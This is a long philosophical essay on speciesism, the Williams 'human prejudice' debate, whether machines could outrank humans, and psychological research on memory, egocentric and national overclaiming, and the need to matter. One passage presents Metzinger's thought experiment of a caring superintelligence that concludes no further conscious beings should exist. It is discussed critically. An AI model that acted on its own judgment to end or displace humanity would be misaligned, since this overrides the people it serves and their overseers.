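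In *Speciesism and moral status* (2009), Singer concludes that people should replace the belief that all human lives have equal value with a graduated view that covers both humans and animals. His defense of killing some severely disabled newborns provoked outrage, The New York Review of Books reports. In *Valuing the Lives of People with Profound Intellectual Disabilities* (2021), Brison shares Singer's wish to raise the standing of animals, but argues that giving people with these disabilities the same moral value as pigs or dogs does not achieve it, and that there are better ways.

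Someone may be more certain that humans without the special mental capacities have full moral status than that status depends on those capacities. That person can reverse the argument and conclude that something else gives these humans full status, perhaps simply being human. Logic alone does not settle which argument to accept. But a graduated scale based on capacity, which raises pigs closer to humans, has a further implication if status can rise without limit. It would rank a machine with feelings and a far greater mind above every human alive, so humans could have a much lower status than their technological successors.

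### Williams on the human prejudice

The best-known defence of putting humans first is Bernard Williams's *The Human Prejudice*, an essay that appeared in 2006, three years after his death.

Williams begins with absolute importance, which he considers an illusion. Renaissance writers who celebrated humanity believed that humans mattered in the scheme of things, and so did Martin Luther, who thought humans were hideously fallen. Williams finds the same assumption in people who feel crushed by the size of the universe, because they think humans have failed a test of cosmic significance. He argues that there is no such test because there is no cosmic point of view. Kahane has since disputed this.

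Humans can still be more important *to humans*. A woman who saves a stranger's child before a stranger's dog need not think that children are more important in an absolute sense. So Williams thinks critics are wrong to accuse everyone who favours humans of that belief.

If critics ask for a reason to favour humans, Williams answers that "it's a human being" already is one. People who hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building send all the help they can without asking about anyone's mental powers. Racists and sexists, he argues, have seldom rested their case on "he's black" or "she's a woman". When they had to justify themselves, they made false claims about intelligence or character. People who favour humans do not usually look for a further reason, and the obvious ones would not help them. Humans have literature and technology, but it is hard to see what that has to do with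 whether they may eat sheep. Saying that literature simply makes the world better than the variety of insects does would bring back the idea of absolute importance.

Williams makes the same point about self-awareness and the other capacities that critics prefer to species membership. If these capacities matter because humans value them, then humanity matters too, because humans also value it. If they matter because the world is simply better for containing them, that answer again appeals to absolute importance. Singer would give neither answer, because as a utilitarian he ultimately appeals to suffering, which Williams discusses next.

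Utilitarians often imagine an ideal observer who knows everything and takes on all suffering equally. Ordinary sympathy fades with distance, so the observer is meant to show what unbiased concern would be like. Williams asks what it would be like to take on all that suffering, even for a few seconds. Every burn and every animal in a predator's jaws would be as vivid as one's own pain. He calls this "an ultimate horror, an unendurable nightmare", and thinks that anyone who acted on it would annihilate the planet. He concludes that people's inability to care equally about all suffering is not a prejudice but a condition of their sanity. This does not excuse cruelty, and Williams regards concern for animals as part of a humane outlook. He also thinks that critics of speciesism are quite often right about particular policies.

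Williams's argument about reasons is weaker than it looks. A racist whose only reason was "he's white" would be just as prejudiced as one with a theory. Williams admits that the difference in structure does not prove that favouring humans isn't a prejudice. The nightmare also doesn't count against every use of impartial reasoning. A health minister deciding where to send vaccines has to know how many children would fall ill, but she does not have to feel each child's fever. Williams does show that people cannot become impartial just by extending ordinary sympathy to everything.

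### Collaborators and resisters

People have never had to defend their preference for humans to the animals it disadvantages, because animals cannot ask them to. At the end of the essay, Williams imagines creatures who could ask for a justification.

Williams imagines the arrival of aliens who are intelligent and technologically advanced, and who live together by rules they understand. Their arrival would raise much more than the question of how humans should treat them. The ethics would be fairly easy if the aliens came to kill everyone, because humans would defend themselves, or if they offered help that humans could recognise as help. In one of Williams's harder cases, the aliens are kind, but their faces seethe with what seem to be worms, and they want to live very closely with humans and make the world more disgusting by human standards.

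In the other case, the aliens are moderately good-looking, extremely benevolent and reasonable. They have been much better than humans at running peaceful societies. They have learned that such societies need to be managed, and that too much self-assertion by a species, or too much cultural autonomy, destabilises them. So they will painlessly rid humans of their prejudices and as many cultural peculiarities as necessary.

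Williams expects humans to disagree about this. Some would join the aliens on principle, not just because resistance would fail, and he suspects that utilitarians would be among them. Others would resist under banners such as "Defend humanity". They would appeal to loyalty to their species, which Williams compares to Basque separatists' loyalty to the Basques. His main conclusion is that people already rely on this ethical idea whenever they give someone special consideration for being human. They never have to spell it out, because no other creature they know could use the same idea on behalf of its own species.

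The collaborators need arguments that the aliens could share. Williams says that even if there are moral principles for all rational beings, these may not tell two very different species how to live together. The best arrangement might be a non-aggression pact. If humans and aliens live together, the shared principles might not protect human peculiarities, because the aliens may know from long experience that tolerating such peculiarities leads to instability and injustice.

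Williams then supposes that these fair-minded and well-informed aliens decide that humans are beyond reform, and that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. The collaborators may be reluctant to agree, but Williams doesn't see how they could be sure that their reluctance wasn't just another self-serving prejudice. He thinks the only question left at this point is "Which side are you on?"

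But people could resist for reasons other than loyalty. If the benevolent managers were Norwegians who planned to remove everyone else's peculiarities, painlessly and without asking, most people would object that nobody had consented. They could make the same objection to the aliens. An impartial moralist who gives enough weight to consent can join the resisters without any special attachment to the human species. Someone who judges everything by total welfare, though, may have to agree to humanity's removal.

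### When people build the newcomers

Capable machines, like Williams's aliens and unlike animals, could argue back. People are already taking sides. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly used the word "speciesist" for someone who put humans ahead of digital life. But Williams stipulates that his aliens are benevolent, whereas engineers would have to make machines benevolent and then convince everyone else that they had succeeded. Someone who opposes handing power to machines because she doubts their goodwill is not showing a prejudice in favor of humans. There is also more reason to be suspicious of collaborators, because those in Williams's story have nothing special to gain from alien rule, while people who own the machines might gain a great deal.

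People can't choose whether the aliens arrive, but they can choose not to build a machine, and that choice wrongs no machine. In *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) make this point about "posthumans", descendants whom technology has radically changed. They think partiality can give people reason to refuse to replace humans with superior posthumans, even if the change would be a clear benefit from an impartial standpoint.

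Pugh and colleagues reject Williams's view that partiality towards humans needs no further support, and base it on the philosopher Thomas Hurka's account of loyalty. Hurka argues that people may be partial to those with whom they share a history, provided that the history produced something good. A former SS soldier has no such claim to favour his old comrades. A man also has no reason to favour a perfect replica of his wife, because he shares no past with it. Humans have developed their distinctive abilities together and have produced science, art and a good deal of welfare. Humanity has also done evil, but Pugh and colleagues think the good plausibly outweighs it.

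This partiality is fairly weak in everyday cases. It could break a tie between rescuing a human and an equally developed alien, but it would not justify saving a permanently unconscious human instead of the alien. It could still permit people, up to a point, to save humanity instead of a more valuable alien civilisation, just as parents may save their own family. But if machines spent two centuries doing science and making music with humans, they would also share a good history with humans, and Hurka's test would begin to count in the machines' favour.

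### Replies to Williams

Julian Savulescu, one of the three authors, had earlier attacked Williams in a chapter on what humans would owe to enhanced beings. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams against that chapter and against Singer.

Savulescu argues that the structural difference between racism and favouring humans is accidental, because racists could treat race as a reason that needs no support, and people who favour humans could invent bad theories, such as that humans have souls. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes actually work, and that a contingent fact about people can still be a deep one. That is a fair reading of Williams, but it does not answer Savulescu's main point. The depth of an attachment does not justify it, since a racist's attachment to his race may also be deep.

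Savulescu also denies that critics of the human prejudice need a cosmic order. He argues that pain is bad, and that its badness gives people a reason to relieve it whether or not they care. Williams rejected such reasons. He thought a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from what already motivates her could lead her to decide to do it. Grau observes that Savulescu could be right about this and still not refute Williams, because if reasons can exist independently of what people care about, there might be a reason to care about humanity.

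Savulescu tests Williams's burning building example by filling the building with permanently unconscious human beings. The urge to mobilise every available resource is then much weaker, and he concludes that people really value *persons*, beings with capacities such as autonomy and self-awareness. But the example only shows that consciousness matters a great deal. A fairer test would compare a permanently unconscious woman with a permanently unconscious dog, and many people would surely save the woman. Grau borrows another example from the philosopher Cora Diamond, who has also defended Williams. People do not eat their dead, even though a corpse has no mental capacities. They also bury strangers who have no relatives, which counts against the objection that they are only sparing relatives' feelings.

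Savulescu repeatedly calls species membership arbitrary because it depends only on chromosomes or the ability to interbreed. He imagines people discovering that half the population is made of silicon, and predicts that nobody would mind much. Grau accepts the prediction but argues that Savulescu is using the wrong concept of a human. He says the everyday concept is older than genetics and would include the silicon people. This makes the preference for humans easier to defend but also less exclusive. If silicon people can count as human because they live human lives, a robot that grew up in a family and had friends and a job might one day count too.

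Singer and Savulescu both object that Williams's ideal observer attends only to suffering. Their own observer would also take in happiness, and would want to destroy the planet only if misery outweighed everything good. Grau doubts that the happiness would much console anyone who really felt all the pain. He compares the observer to Alyosha in *The Brothers Karamazov*, who would refuse to create a happy world if it depended on torturing one child. But destroying this world would kill billions of people who want to go on living, whereas declining to create a world deprives nobody. Grau acknowledges this difference, and it seems large enough for Singer's reply to succeed.

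Savulescu says that self-interest could justify resisting posthumans who try to kill humans for the sake of a better world. Grau objects that this changes the subject, since Williams was asking whether resistance would be *morally* right. On that question Savulescu leans towards the collaborators, writing that "we might have reason to save or create such vastly superior lives" and not continue the human line. He and his co-authors later defended the view that we are permitted to refuse, which is compatible with having some reason to create them.

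Singer answers Williams more directly. He thinks it fanciful that a fair and far-sighted judge could find no alternative to removing humanity. But if there were no other way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he would reject the tribal instinct and say, "I'm on the side that does what is right." He has a point about loyalty, since a soldier ordered to burn down a village is asking the wrong question if he asks only which side he is on. But it does not follow that the right side is the one with the greatest total welfare, and the resisters also think they are doing what is right. One philosopher accepts the removal of humanity, which another offers as an absurd consequence. Grau sees this as a clash of sensibilities and doubts that argument will ever fully resolve it.

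### Persons, humans and creatures

Shelly Kagan, a philosopher at Yale, had long found Singer's charge compelling, but Kagan (2016), in *What's wrong with speciesism?*, argues that Singer never showed speciesism to be a mere prejudice. Jaquet, in *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, restates the criticism as a dilemma. Equal consideration might mean that similar interests always count equally, but this has counterexamples. Many people think, for instance, that a murderer's interest in freedom counts for less than an innocent person's. Or it might mean that similar interests count equally unless there is a morally relevant difference between those who have them. In that case Singer has assumed, without proving it, that species is not such a difference. According to Jaquet, Singer chose the first reading and so has to deal with the counterexamples.

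Kagan also thinks that most people are not speciesists. Superman comes from another planet, but few people would think his pain mattered less for that reason. Kagan suggests that most people instead accept "modal personism", which gives special weight to persons and to beings who could have been persons. A baby with severe brain damage from an accident before birth could have been a person, but a healthy mouse could not. Kagan thinks the view deserves further thought, but he is not confident that it is right. In *Why Speciesism is Wrong* (2016), Singer replies that defenders of natural law have long held this view and that critics have already written about it extensively.

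Under modal personism, humans would not outrank machines that were persons. The phrase "could have been a person" is also hard to interpret when applied to machines. If artificial persons are possible, the computer in a supermarket till might have been one with enough power and different software. A modal personist therefore needs some reason to count the baby but not the till.

In "Humanism" (2018), the philosopher Kieran Setiya argues that species membership itself matters morally. He holds that people have reasons to care about human beings that do not apply to other animals, and that human beings have rights against people that other animals lack. On his view, a child born with the most severe cognitive disability has the same worth as anyone else because she is human. This avoids the conclusion about disability that makes Singer's graduated view so hard to accept. But being human may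 be sufficient for this standing without being necessary, so a machine could qualify on some other ground.

In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), the Harvard philosopher Christine Korsgaard agrees with Williams that nothing is important in absolute terms. She argues that whatever is important must be important *to* some person or animal. Williams uses this idea to defend people who put humans first, but Korsgaard uses it to undermine the claim that humans are more important than animals, because she can find no standpoint from which that could be true. A man's life is more important to him than a rabbit's, but the rabbit's life matters to the rabbit. Her idea rules out any cosmic ranking, whether it puts humans at the top or makes everyone equal, so she needs further arguments to show that people owe anything to rabbits. It also suggests testing whether anything is important to a machine. If nothing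 is, the machine could run the world without having any interests for humans to weigh.

### How people choose between humans and animals

Psychologists have measured how strongly people favour humans. Lucius Caviola, Jim Everett and Nadira Faber developed a Speciesism Scale, which asks people how much they agree with statements about the moral standing of animals, and tested it in five studies. Scores stayed much the same over four weeks. Caviola reports in *The Psychology of Speciesism* that men scored higher than women, but that scores did not vary with age or education. High scorers were more willing to spend time helping homeless people than campaigning for basic rights for chimpanzees.

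People with higher scores also tended to score higher on racism, sexism, homophobia and the belief that strong groups should dominate weak ones, and lower on empathy and open-minded thinking. Caviola suggests that anyone who condemns racism might therefore question speciesism. This is weak evidence against speciesism, because two attitudes can be correlated when only one of them is mistaken. If racists were unusually fond of their own families, that would not make family affection wrong. The correlations do count against the idea that people favour humans purely out of warmth towards humanity, since that motive would give them no reason to look down on other races.

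Caviola found that people's beliefs that humans are cleverer or suffer more explain only a small part of their preference for humans. When asked whether to help a chimpanzee or a human with a severe mental disability, people were much more willing to help the human, even if they thought the chimpanzee was more intelligent and could suffer more. In *Humans First* (2022), Caviola and other colleagues ran six studies with 2,217 people. Most participants put humans first even when the animals had equal or greater mental capacities. This goes against Kagan's suggestion that hardly anyone is a speciesist, although a modal personist might still say that the disabled human could have been a person.

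Many participants in *Humans First* also thought that members of any species should favour their own, which is close to the loyalty Williams defended. Others believed that humans have a higher value in an absolute sense, a view Williams called an illusion and said nobody needed to hold. Loyalty to humanity cannot explain everything in the data either. People were much more likely to help dogs than pigs, although neither animal is human and people knew that the two are about equally intelligent.

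Hopster lists other experiments with similar results. People are more reluctant to harm a few humans to save more humans than to harm a few animals to save more animals. They would also rather have a driverless car kill a cat or a dog than a person. None of these studies included a choice between a human and a machine with a mind, so they are only indirect evidence of how people would make that choice.

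Children favor humans over animals less strongly than adults do. In two studies, Matti Wilks and colleagues (2021) gave 622 adults and children aged five to nine moral dilemmas in which they chose between saving some number of humans and some number of dogs or pigs. Nearly all the adults chose to save one human over even 100 dogs or pigs. Children often chose to save several dogs over one human, and many valued a dog's life as much as a human's. They valued pigs less, but most still chose to save ten pigs over one human. Wilks and colleagues conclude that the belief that humans matter far more than animals appears late in development and that people probably learn it from society.

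### What a learned preference would prove

Freud had said something similar about children a century earlier, on much thinner evidence. If he and Wilks are right, people are not simply born ranking humans as far above animals as adults do, and a generation taught differently might rank animals, or machines, differently. This weakens any claim that humans cannot help putting their own species so far ahead.

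This difference between children and adults doesn't show that the adults are wrong. Children also have to be taught arithmetic, and they have to learn that slavery is wrong. Adults know more than a five-year-old about what a person loses by dying, such as plans for the next thirty years and children who need her, and this may be why they value human lives more. Or they may just have picked up a convention that suits them. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to find out what changes children's minds. An innate preference would be no more reliable than a learned one, since natural selection favours attitudes that help genes to spread, whether or not they are correct.

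Jaquet has tried to debunk the preference for humans. Hopster explains that Jaquet traces speciesist attitudes to the cognitive dissonance of people who eat meat. On this account, people who dislike hurting animals but still eat them can relieve their discomfort by deciding that animals matter little. If the attitude arises this way, it is poor evidence of what animals are worth. The argument casts less doubt on the belief that humans matter a great deal, which a vegetarian can hold just as firmly.

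People don't eat machines, so the explanation does not apply to machines directly. But a factory owner who profited from running machines day and night would have a similar motive for deciding that they felt nothing. A company that sold artificial companions would have a motive for persuading its customers that the companions had feelings.

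## Memory, self-belief and the feeling of being central, 1979 to 2026

Guilt about eating meat could at most explain why people rank humans above the animals they eat. The critics' broader explanation starts with autobiographical memory and self-belief. Psychologists have good evidence that people overrate their own part in events, and even their nation's, but the claim that they also overrate their species' part is largely guesswork.

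### Memories with oneself in the frame

An episodic memory is a memory of a particular event, such as seeing a dog in the park yesterday. An autobiographical memory also places the event in the rememberer's own life. Holt's *In This Is All* describes an autobiographical memory as one in which you appear in the frame. A man who recalls his first day at school this way remembers the classroom and a feeling of dread, and also sees himself as the boy who felt it.

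Psychologists distinguish episodic from autobiographical memory in different ways. Endel Tulving, who introduced the idea of episodic memory in 1972, thought it included a sense of reliving one's own past. *The Development of autobiographical memory* (Fivush) describes autobiographical memory as a uniquely human system that joins past experiences into a life story. Fivush keeps the word "episodic" for the simpler memory of what happened where and when, which many animals seem to have. Prescott and Dominey (2024) take a position between these two in *Synthesizing the temporal self*. They think a small child can remember an event as her own before she has a life story to put it in.

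Children recognise themselves in a mirror at 18 to 24 months, and by age two they can recall things that have happened to them. Three-year-olds can describe past events in the first person and imagine plausible future ones. From about four, children begin to think of time as a line that exists independently of them, though Holt reports that eight-year-olds still do no better than chance at ordering events more than a few months old. People do not string their memories into a coherent life story until adolescence. Theorists disagree about when the process starts, and *Development in the Organization of Episodic Memories in Middle Childhood and Adolescence* lists estimates ranging from before birth to age six.

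Children whose mothers reminisce with them in more detail tend to tell fuller and more coherent stories about their own lives, so a child partly learns from adults to be the main character of her memories. Some adults say they never came to see their lives as stories. The philosopher Galen Strawson calls himself an "episodic", meaning that he can remember his boyhood experiences without feeling that the boy was him. He says he lives very happily without a life story.

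Remembering an event with oneself at the centre is no more a mistake than seeing the world through human eyes. A woman evacuated from a railway station will remember the evacuation from where she stood, because that is the only view she had. She is mistaken only if she concludes that she was central to the evacuation itself.

Autobiographical memory may not remain uniquely human. Prescott and other engineers gave iCub, a humanoid robot, a memory that reconstructs past scenes in response to what the robot senses or a cue from someone else. Prescott and Dominey think that robots with language are making progress towards a narrative self. They leave open whether any machine could experience a memory as its own.

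### How goals shape recall

*The Construction of Autobiographical Memories in the Self-Memory System* (Conway and Pleydell-Pearce, 2000) proposes a model in which a person builds each memory afresh from stored knowledge. The person's current goals, which the paper calls the "working self", control what comes to mind.

Conway, Singer and Tagini (2004), in *The Self and Autobiographical Memory*, describe the stored knowledge of one's life as layered. The top layer is a rough outline of the whole life. The layers below it hold periods such as "when I was at university", then general events such as "our Sunday dinners", and finally the sights and feelings of a particular moment. Someone trying to remember usually starts in the middle. A woman asked about her student days might think of the Sunday dinners, work out which flat she was living in, and only then picture a pan on fire at one of them.

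Memory in this system has to meet two conflicting demands. It must be accurate enough for a person to keep track of what she is doing, so that she doesn't keep going back to check whether she locked the front door, and it must support a stable picture of who she is. Conway and colleagues think accuracy matters most in the short term. Most memories of a day's events soon disappear, and the few that survive become tied to longer-lasting knowledge about the self, where they mainly help keep that picture coherent. The working self makes memories that confirm the picture easy to recall, and it may distort or block memories that threaten it.

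Stanley and De Brigard (2019) apply a similar idea to morality. Most people often do things they consider wrong yet remain convinced that they are good, and Stanley and De Brigard argue that autobiographical memory helps them stay convinced.

Conway's model gives critics of human importance only limited support. In the model, memory preserves the picture people already have of themselves, whether or not it is flattering. Someone who thinks himself a failure should easily recall his failures. Memory could therefore maintain a sense of importance in people who have one, but the model does not explain where that sense came from.

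### Greenwald's totalitarian ego

The American psychologist Anthony Greenwald thought that people are biased in their own favour. In *The Totalitarian Ego* (1980), he compares the self to the regime in George Orwell's *1984*, which constantly rewrites history to make itself look infallible. He attributes three biases to the self.

He calls one of them *egocentricity*. People remember the past as "a drama in which self was the leading player". When the members of a group perform in turn, each remembers his own performance well and the ones just before and after it badly. People also overrate their influence on events. They act as if choosing their own lottery ticket made it more likely to win, and political leaders tend to assume that a foreign government's actions are responses to their own.

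Greenwald coined the word *beneffectance* for the tendency to take credit for success and deny responsibility for failure. In a 1967 experiment, people believed they were working in pairs to track a moving target, and learned only how well the pair had done. They took credit for good scores and blamed their partners for most of the bad ones. Those who heard that their pair was average tended to assume that they had done better than average and that a weak partner had lowered the score.

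*Conservatism* is resistance to changing one's mind, and it includes a tendency to forget that one has changed it. Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell asked students how much control students should have over the curriculum. A week later they had those who favoured student control write essays against it, which moved their opinions by about 10 points on a 60-point scale. When these students tried to recall their original answers, they were wrong by about 10 points. They remembered always having held their new opinion, and most did not realise it had changed.

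This third bias would preserve whatever someone already believed, so it does not favour human exceptionalism over rival views such as the belief that machines will replace humanity. It also makes people unreliable at recalling their own past complacency. Someone who was sure in 2015 that no machine would ever write a decent poem may sincerely remember having always expected that one would.

Greenwald found the same biases beyond the individual, in scientific theories, whose supporters count successes in the theory's favour and blame failures on the scientist who ran the experiment. He also cites a study of students who said "we won" after their university's football team won but "they lost" after it lost. They included the team in the self only when that was flattering. If people treat humanity the same way, they may take some credit for Shakespeare and the Moon landings, but they might also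 stop saying "we" if humanity began to lose.

Most of this evidence came from laboratory experiments on students, at a time when psychologists seldom repeated one another's work. Greenwald cites data showing that psychologists tend to disregard results that contradict their hypotheses.

### Claiming more than one's share

The best-known demonstration of egocentricity is a study of housework. In "Egocentric Biases in Availability and Attribution" (1979), the psychologists Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly asked husbands and wives separately how much of the responsibility for various household activities was theirs. For most activities, the two answers added up to more than 100%, so at least one partner was overclaiming, or taking more than a fair share of the credit for a joint result. Ross and Sicoly thought this happened largely because people recall their own contributions more easily.

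This could happen without any vanity. Suppose Anna and Ben have each washed the dishes 30 times. Each remembers 80% of their own turns (24) but only 40% of the other's (12). Anna therefore remembers 36 turns, 24 of them hers, and concludes that she does two thirds of the washing-up. Ben concludes the same about himself, so their claims add up to 133%.

Now suppose Anna did it 40 times and Ben 20. Anna remembers 32 of her own turns and 8 of Ben's, and claims 80%. Ben remembers 16 of his own and 16 of hers, and claims 50%. Their claims total 130%. Ben overstates his share more than Anna overstates hers, even though his claim sounds modest.

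The couples also claimed too much responsibility for some things that nobody is proud of, such as starting arguments. People trying to look good would have played these down. Memory explains the pattern better than vanity, since people would also find their own bad behaviour easier to recall than their partner's.

Roediger and Jäggi (2024) note in *Nationalism as a Roadblock to a Transnational, Global World* that overclaiming increases with the size of the group. This also follows from the arithmetic. If ten people shared the washing-up equally and, like Anna and Ben, each remembered their own turns twice as well as anyone else's, each would claim about 18% instead of 10%, and the total would rise to 182%. With this bias, the total would stay below 200% however large the group became.

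### National shares of world history

The same exercise with countries produces far larger totals. In *We Made History*, Zaromb, Liu and colleagues (2018) asked 6,185 students in 35 countries what percentage of world history their own country had contributed, from 0 to 100%. The average answer ranged from 11% in Switzerland to 61% in Russia. Students in the United States gave a fairly ordinary 30%, despite their country's reputation for exceptionalism. The 35 averages added up to 1,156%, even though they left out ancient Greece and most of Africa, and the contributions of all societies can total only 100%.

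Scientific American's *Which Countries Are the Stars of World History?* points out that with nearly 200 countries in the world, people's estimates of their own country's share of world history should average a little over half a percent. They actually averaged about 33%. Zaromb and colleagues call this "national narcissism", but suggest that much of it may come from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common or important something is by how easily examples come to mind. Norwegian children learn Norwegian history at school, so Norwegian examples come to mind first.

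Pride seems to play a small part. Singal (2018), in *"National narcissism" is rife, finds survey of 35 countries*, reports that students with more national pride gave higher estimates, but the correlation was only 0.2, so pride accounted for about 4% of the variation. In some countries there was no significant connection. The students in each country came from a single university, so they may not have been typical of their compatriots.

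Such large numbers are also hard to explain by ease of recall. If all countries had contributed equally, a student who relied on memory as Anna and Ben do would reach 33% only if she remembered her own country's contributions about 95 times as well as the average foreign country's. Some students may know that little about countries such as Bhutan, but a more likely explanation is that many of them were not thinking about shares of a fixed total.

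Gahner develops this objection in *National narcissism and proportion estimation in surveys*. People are bad at estimating proportions, particularly when the question is vague. The students could not answer "don't know", and it was unclear what counted as a contribution to world history. Someone who says "40%" may mean "quite a lot", and might say the same about several other countries. There is also no correct figure to compare the answers with. The three countries with the highest averages, Russia, the United Kingdom and India, probably did contribute more than Switzerland.

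### Why countries overclaim

Two later studies help to separate these explanations. *Why do we overestimate the importance of the country we live in?* (Warren, 2020) describes research in which Morgan Quinn Ross and colleagues invented a country called Oloram and asked people how much of its history was due to one of its territories, Adivigan. They reminded participants that the shares of all the territories should add up to 100%. When Oloram had five territories, people gave Adivigan 23%, close to an equal share of 20%. But when it had 50, they gave it 12%, six times an equal share.

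Nobody is proud of Adivigan, so pride cannot be the cause. Ross and colleagues think people focus on the territory they are asked about and lump the others together. When participants had to rate all five territories, they gave each one 20%, but when they rated only one, they gave it 39%. In a version with 20 territories, people who knew only that Adivigan was one of them gave it 14%, while those who had read detailed facts about its banks and rare trees gave it 36%.

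On average, Americans credit their home state with 18% of US history, though an equal share would be 2%. In another study, people credited an imaginary territory, one of 50 in its country, with about 12%. The two studies are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that well over half of the excess might remain if people had no attachment to the place.

Misjudging small proportions is only part of the explanation. Roediger, Abel and colleagues (2019), in *Competing national memories of World War II*, surveyed 1,338 people from 11 countries. When they asked people from eight of the Allied countries how much their own country had contributed to the victory, the countries' average claims added up to 309%. They then asked the same people to divide 100% of the credit among the eight countries and "other countries", which made the question less vague and removed most of the arithmetic errors.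 Every country's claim for itself fell, some by more than half, but the claims still added up to 191%.

Outsiders gave the same eight countries shares that added up to only 86%. The gap between 86% and 191% is the best evidence in this research that people overrate their own group, because everyone was dividing the same 100%. It does not show whose estimates were wrong. Russians gave the Soviet Union 64% of the credit, while people from the other countries gave it 20%. Roediger and colleagues remark that if deaths measure a country's contribution, the Soviet Union did carry much of the burden, so the outsiders may have been further from the truth on this point.

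### The end-of-history illusion

Some psychologists think people also overrate how final their present selves are. In "The End of History Illusion" (2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reported studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some said how much their personality, values or tastes had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much theirs would change in the next ten. At every age, people expected to change less over the next decade than people ten years older said they had changed over the past one. People would also pay $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 to see the band that was their favourite ten years ago play now.

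Comparing predictions and memories in this way can suggest an illusion even when no one has made a mistake. Suppose that, out of 100 people, half will become slightly more outgoing over the next decade and half slightly less. None of them knows which group they are in, so the most sensible prediction for each is no change, but ten years later they all report a change. Memory may also exaggerate past change, a possibility that Quoidbach and his colleagues tried to rule out by comparing their results with data from people whose personalities researchers had measured twice. The concert ticket result avoids the first problem, but people may offer more for a distant concert because they expect prices and their own income to rise.

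People who expect to change little can even be right. *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* reports that young adults thought they had become more open and extraverted over the past ten years but expected neither trait to change in the next ten. This roughly matches the course of openness, which increases until adolescence and then stays level until old age. *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* considers a motive for the pattern, at least among British people, who may like to think they have improved so much that there is little room for further improvement.

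A more modest claim has better evidence. People's personalities keep developing throughout life, yet *Personality traits are less stable than people think* notes that laypeople expect their personalities to stay relatively fixed but their well-being to change.

None of these studies tested whether the same illusion explains why some people accept that humans evolved from apes but treat today's humans as the finished product. Someone could also expect humans to stay the same and still expect them to lose their leading role, since they could lose it to machines without changing.

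### Three theories of the need to matter

Biases of memory do not explain why anyone should care about being important. Three theories trace that concern to a deeper need.

The anthropologist Ernest Becker argued in *The Denial of Death* (1973) that people cannot bear the knowledge that they will die, so they devote themselves to something that seems likely to outlast them, such as a religion or a nation. He described self-esteem as the sense of playing a worthwhile part in it. Psychologists later developed this into terror management theory, which predicts that people who have just thought about death will defend their worldview more strongly. In a typical experiment, some American students wrote about their own death and others about watching television. All of them then read one essay praising the United States and one criticising it. Those who had written about death more strongly preferred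 the author who praised their country.

Many Labs 4 repeated this experiment in 21 laboratories with more than 2,000 participants and found little or no effect, even where the original researchers had advised on the procedure. Defenders of the theory replied that some laboratories had recruited too few people. The experiment was one of the theory's classic results, and the failure to replicate it casts doubt on others that used the same method, though it does not by itself refute Becker.

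One of those other studies comes closest to testing human exceptionalism directly. In 2001 Jamie Goldenberg and her colleagues reported that, after thinking about death, people were more drawn to an essay that described humans as distinct from animals. If the result is sound, fear of death can make people want humans to be special. But Becker's theory would explain enthusiasm for successors just as well. Moravec hoped that machines would carry human culture far into the future, and that hope could give someone the same sense of contributing to something that never dies.

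The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger uses the term "existence bias" for the tendency of living beings to do almost anything to go on existing. In a 2017 essay he imagined a superintelligent machine that cares about humans and knows them better than they know themselves. It concludes that conscious life contains more suffering than joy, and that it would be kindest if no more conscious beings came into existence. Metzinger suggests that humans could not accept this conclusion even if it were correct, because of their existence bias, which the machine lacks.

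This is a thought experiment, and Metzinger does not measure the bias. Calling the will to live a bias assumes that it leads people away from a correct answer, so he would first have to show that life is not worth living. The will to live is also different from a belief in one's importance. A man clinging to a raft wants to survive, but he need not think that his survival matters to anyone else. The psychologists Scott Eidelman, Christian Crandall and Jennifer Pattershall had already used the same term in 2009 for the tendency to assume that whatever exists is good. Their version is more relevant to how people judge humanity, since it could lead them to approve of human dominance simply because humans are dominant now.

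In *The Mattering Instinct* (2026), the American philosopher and novelist Rebecca Goldstein argues that the need to matter is central to human life. Horgan (2026) explains in *The Upside and Downside of Our Longing to Matter* that Goldstein thinks all organisms struggle to survive, but only humans need to convince themselves that their lives are worth the struggle. They do this through "mattering projects", which range from poetry to making chocolate. The people she portrays include the composer Scott Joplin, who devoted himself to an opera that the public ignored, and a neo-Nazi who later renounced his past (New Books Network, *Rebecca Newberger Goldstein, "The Mattering Instinct"*).

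Portraits like these show that some people long to matter, but not that everyone does, because people without a consuming project seldom get into such books. Strawson, with his happy-go-lucky life, sounds like a counterexample. Longing to matter is also different from believing that you do. William James, another of her subjects, suffered from depression as a young man, and someone may long to matter because he suspects that he does not. The longing usually isn't about the species, either. Joplin wanted his own opera to matter, and humanity's survival would have been little comfort to him if everyone had forgotten it.

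Goldstein also proposes a test for separating good projects from bad ones. It is based on entropy, which physicists often explain as disorder and which always increases in the universe as a whole. Good projects foster life and creativity, and so resist entropy, while hatred and oppression speed it up. Goldstein herself warns that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". Horgan admires the book, but its test is hard to apply. Living things stay orderly only by increasing the entropy around them, and a well-drilled army can be more orderly than a family. The test might even favour successors, if machines could keep complex activity going long after humans had died out. But Goldstein told Horgan that she does not want our species to end and wants us to put up a good fight.

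### From the person to the species

None of the studies described here included a question about whether humanity would always be important. The idea that autobiographical memory sustains a belief in humanity's lasting importance is therefore a hypothesis, and there are reasons to doubt it.

When Anna remembers doing more of the washing-up than she did, she exaggerates her importance relative to Ben, not the importance of humans relative to everything else. Russians and Americans arguing over who won the war are also comparing humans with other humans. For the same bias to favour the species, a person would have to identify with humanity as a whole and compare it with something that isn't human. People can identify with humanity, but Roediger and Jäggi think that loyalty to nations makes this difficult.

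Experiments by Wilks and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. In moral choices, children aged five to nine favored humans over dogs much less than adults did, although most of the children would already have had memories in which they themselves appeared. Such memories therefore do not seem to be enough to produce the adult view. A defender of the hypothesis could answer that the adult view depends on having a life story, which people put together only in adolescence. But adolescents have also spent years at school learning what adults think, which could explain the difference just as well. The children's moral choices also don't show whether they expected humans to stay in charge.

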